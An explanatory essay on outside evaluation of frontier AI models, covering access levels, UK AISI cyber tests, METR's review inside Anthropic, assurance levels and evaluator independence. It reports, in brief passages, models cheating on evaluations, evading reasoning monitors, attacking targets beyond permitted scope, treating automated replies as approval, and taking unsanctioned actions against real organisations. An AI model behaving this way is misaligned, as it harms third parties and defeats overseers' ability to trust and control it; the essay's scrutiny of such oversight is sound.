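The access an outside checker needs depends on the claim being checked. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. To find out how much AI is speeding up a company's own research, a checker needs internal data, results from unreleased models and staff who are free to talk. In the White House accord, six companies promised to bring in an outside "auditor or evaluator", but the accord doesn't say what that person may see.

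### From the public product to the company's files

| What the outsider can use | Claims an outsider can test | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The product on sale | The product performs as advertised, and its safeguards stop ordinary users | What the model could do without safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | The model lacks a dangerous ability | Whether the product's safeguards work |
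| Records of the model's actions and reasoning | The model earned its score honestly | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Model internals, meaning the weights and the activity inside the model as it runs | Good behaviour does not depend on the model recognising a test | How the company decided to release the model |
| Internal documents, data and staff | The company reported all its relevant results and followed its own safety framework | Anything that staff did not record or won't discuss |

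Testers can find serious flaws with little more than the released product. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI used early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws, which could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but then found a way past them that worked about half the time. If CAISI had run out of time sooner, it would have reported the flaws as harmless.

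Public access is less useful for judging how fast AI is advancing, because the companies' strongest models are not public. METR tested public models on skills relevant to AI research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that these skills are also getting harder to measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Results from Anthropic's unreleased models rule that argument out. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off public sale, so Epoch AI had to judge the company's claims about it by compiling all the public evidence it could find.

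A model version described as "without safeguards" may still have some. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model. Relaxing an outside filter doesn't remove the refusals a model learned in training, so a tester who wants to measure ability has to ask whether the developer switched off the filters, the trained refusals, or both.

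Records matter because a score alone doesn't show how the model got it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A model's written reasoning can also help explain why it did something, but this evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to try.

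Outsiders rarely get to study a model's internals, though doing so could help them judge whether test results hold outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond a test's specific settings. With that access, a researcher could look for signs that the model has detected a test, suppress them and see whether it then behaves worse.

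### Rerunning a test, running a new one and reviewing the reasoning

"Verification" can mean several things. An outsider who reruns a developer's test under the same conditions can catch a mistake, a lucky run or an invented score, but may also repeat the flaws of a bad test. An outsider who designs a new test can find a danger the developer never looked for. An outsider who only reviews whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion may not need access to the model.

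A rerun of Anthropic's 2025 biology trial with larger groups would have given a more reliable figure for uplift. A new test could have covered practical work, as the trial by Hong and colleagues did. A review of Anthropic's reasoning could have caught the unreachable upper limit.

### The UK institute's new tests

AISI designed the simulations it used to test Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. The table draws on AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The December run counts are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

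| Published in 2026 | Version and access | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, with network access and instructions to attack | Succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks; completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | Completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second one, previously unsolved, in 3 of 10 |
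| September | GPT-6 Astra before release, cyber classifiers off | Completed an attack on simulated targets it had no permission to attack in 29.2% of runs (GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3%, GPT-5.5 none) |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, cyber safeguards off | Compromised a better-protected simulated network in all 11 and all 12 completed runs respectively (Sol in none) |

In April AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so the result probably understates what it can do. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but that it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI did not state in its April post whether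 Anthropic had switched off any safeguards, which a reader would need to know.

The rise from 3 to 6 successes in a month is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If both versions had a 45% success rate, ten attempts each would still produce a gap of at least three successes, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success in the second simulation is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that simulation before.

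Mathur reports that AISI misconfigured the December test, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though no login credentials. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

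OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had stricter safeguards (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). This is relevant to the risk from ordinary customers, but it doesn't contradict AISI's finding about the model's ability. TRT Haber also reports that AISI gave its findings to the prime minister before publication. A government with its own testers can get such results within weeks, instead of waiting what may be many months for a yearly review.

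### When an outside test contradicts the developer

In AISI's September simulations, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack outside the permitted scope. In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, Astra had gone beyond its authorised target in 0% of runs, far less often than Sol. OpenAI also states in its safety overview for Astra that its alignment evaluations show the model is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

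AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the permitted targets to certain local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI could report that detail only because it had the reasoning as well as the result.

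Both sets of results could be accurate, because the two organisations gave the models different tasks. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs that it was in a simulation. Still, OpenAI's word "overall" is hard to defend when a government tester found the opposite ranking in a serious case. Rerunning OpenAI's test might have reproduced the 0%.

### METR's review inside Anthropic

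METR has worked with Anthropic on several reviews of the company's Risk Reports, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In another review, published in November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

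METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

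The review also revised one of Anthropic's published figures. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR got 1.9 from Anthropic's own index of test results because it included models the company had not yet released, so nobody could have made this revision from public data. I'd call it an update rather than a correction, since METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 included the original figure.

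Access also let METR's staff question the implications of the estimate. Anthropic's framework sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, from her reading of the report and the framework, the company appeared to have crossed it. People can therefore accept almost the same estimate but disagree about whether it requires stronger safeguards.

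METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check much of it themselves. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public still has to trust METR's judgement. That is better than trusting only Anthropic, which sells Claude, but much less reliable than letting outsiders examine the evidence.

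### How sure can an auditor be?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the developer. They define an audit broadly, as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims based on deep, secure access to non-public information.

AAL-1 is the best current practice. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

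At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. A government should therefore be suspicious of any auditor who claims today to have shown that a developer hid nothing. METR's November review had some features of AAL-2, including staff interviews and unreleased results, but it studied the speed of research rather than the whole company's safety.

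To keep audits from going out of date, Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list its assumptions and expire when one no longer holds, for instance after a new release. They recommend continuous monitoring of a model's behaviour, periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, and extra reviews after serious incidents. This suits AI better than a yearly audit does, but it would need many more auditors.

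Contributors to the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI and might gain work from the proposal. Bengio and Bommasani, from the two commissioned reviews, also contributed. Brundage and colleagues state that being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim.

### Embedded evaluators since September

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with continuing access to its models and records. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea on 12 September 2026, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is present during training can see problems that a short test before release would miss because the finished model no longer shows them.

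On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They also have company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

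In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR's November review had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. The accord doesn't specify a level of access, so OpenAI could comply with it without providing the access Altman promised.

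### Payment, editing and the next invitation

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is an awkward choice by that standard. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it could still lose business over a harsh report.

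Non-profits can avoid this problem by using their own money, as some would in pilots Anthropic is discussing, but then they need donors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who says evaluators need "a viable business model". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that a public body uses to hire auditors.

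A company can also influence a report by editing it. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

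Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said it let evaluators it already knew control their methods, conclusions and publications, but reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic's rule is more worrying because a new evaluator has the most to gain from pleasing the company. Each report should at least state whether the developer had to approve it.

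Evaluators may also soften their criticism because they want to be invited back. A short testing period adds to this pressure, since an evaluator who runs out of time needs the company's consent to continue. METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5 but 11 weeks for its review of Anthropic's research.

Employees have even more to lose than evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and if so, interviews with OpenAI's staff will be less useful whatever the reason for the firings. Companies could reduce this fear by stating in writing what employees may tell an approved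 evaluator.

### What developers object to

Security is a serious objection to outside access, because outside testers can lose control of a model too. On 28 July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. AISI has since changed the security of its test environments, and it ran the December simulation without internet access.

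Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during its own cyber evaluations. Help Net Security reports that a misconfiguration had left a third-party testing environment connected to the internet. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in July and has since lifted the halt. It had a good safety reason to stop, but a company could suspend a government's voluntary access just as suddenly for a commercial reason. An access agreement could list the grounds for suspension and require the company to announce each suspension publicly, with a date for review.

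Developers also worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to their rivals. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would be reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI at once. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict secrecy agreement, and having AI summarise information that is too sensitive to share. The summaries would need checking, because METR found that Sol made mistakes when reading transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

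Few people have the skills for this work, and it is difficult even for them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that testing groups of AI agents adds many more sources of variation. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, and teams drawn from several organisations when no single one has all the necessary expertise. These measures should help over time, but they won't produce many experienced evaluators by next year. In the meantime, governments could give priority to checking claims that would change a decision, such as a finding that a model falls just short of a threshold.

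The hardest objection is that some information would be dangerous to publish. McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argues that revealing exactly what drives the company's progress would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a good reason to keep the details from the public and competitors, but a much weaker one for withholding them from a government institute that can protect secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. An institute with the full version could then tell a commissioned review whether the redacted evidence supports the auditor's conclusion.
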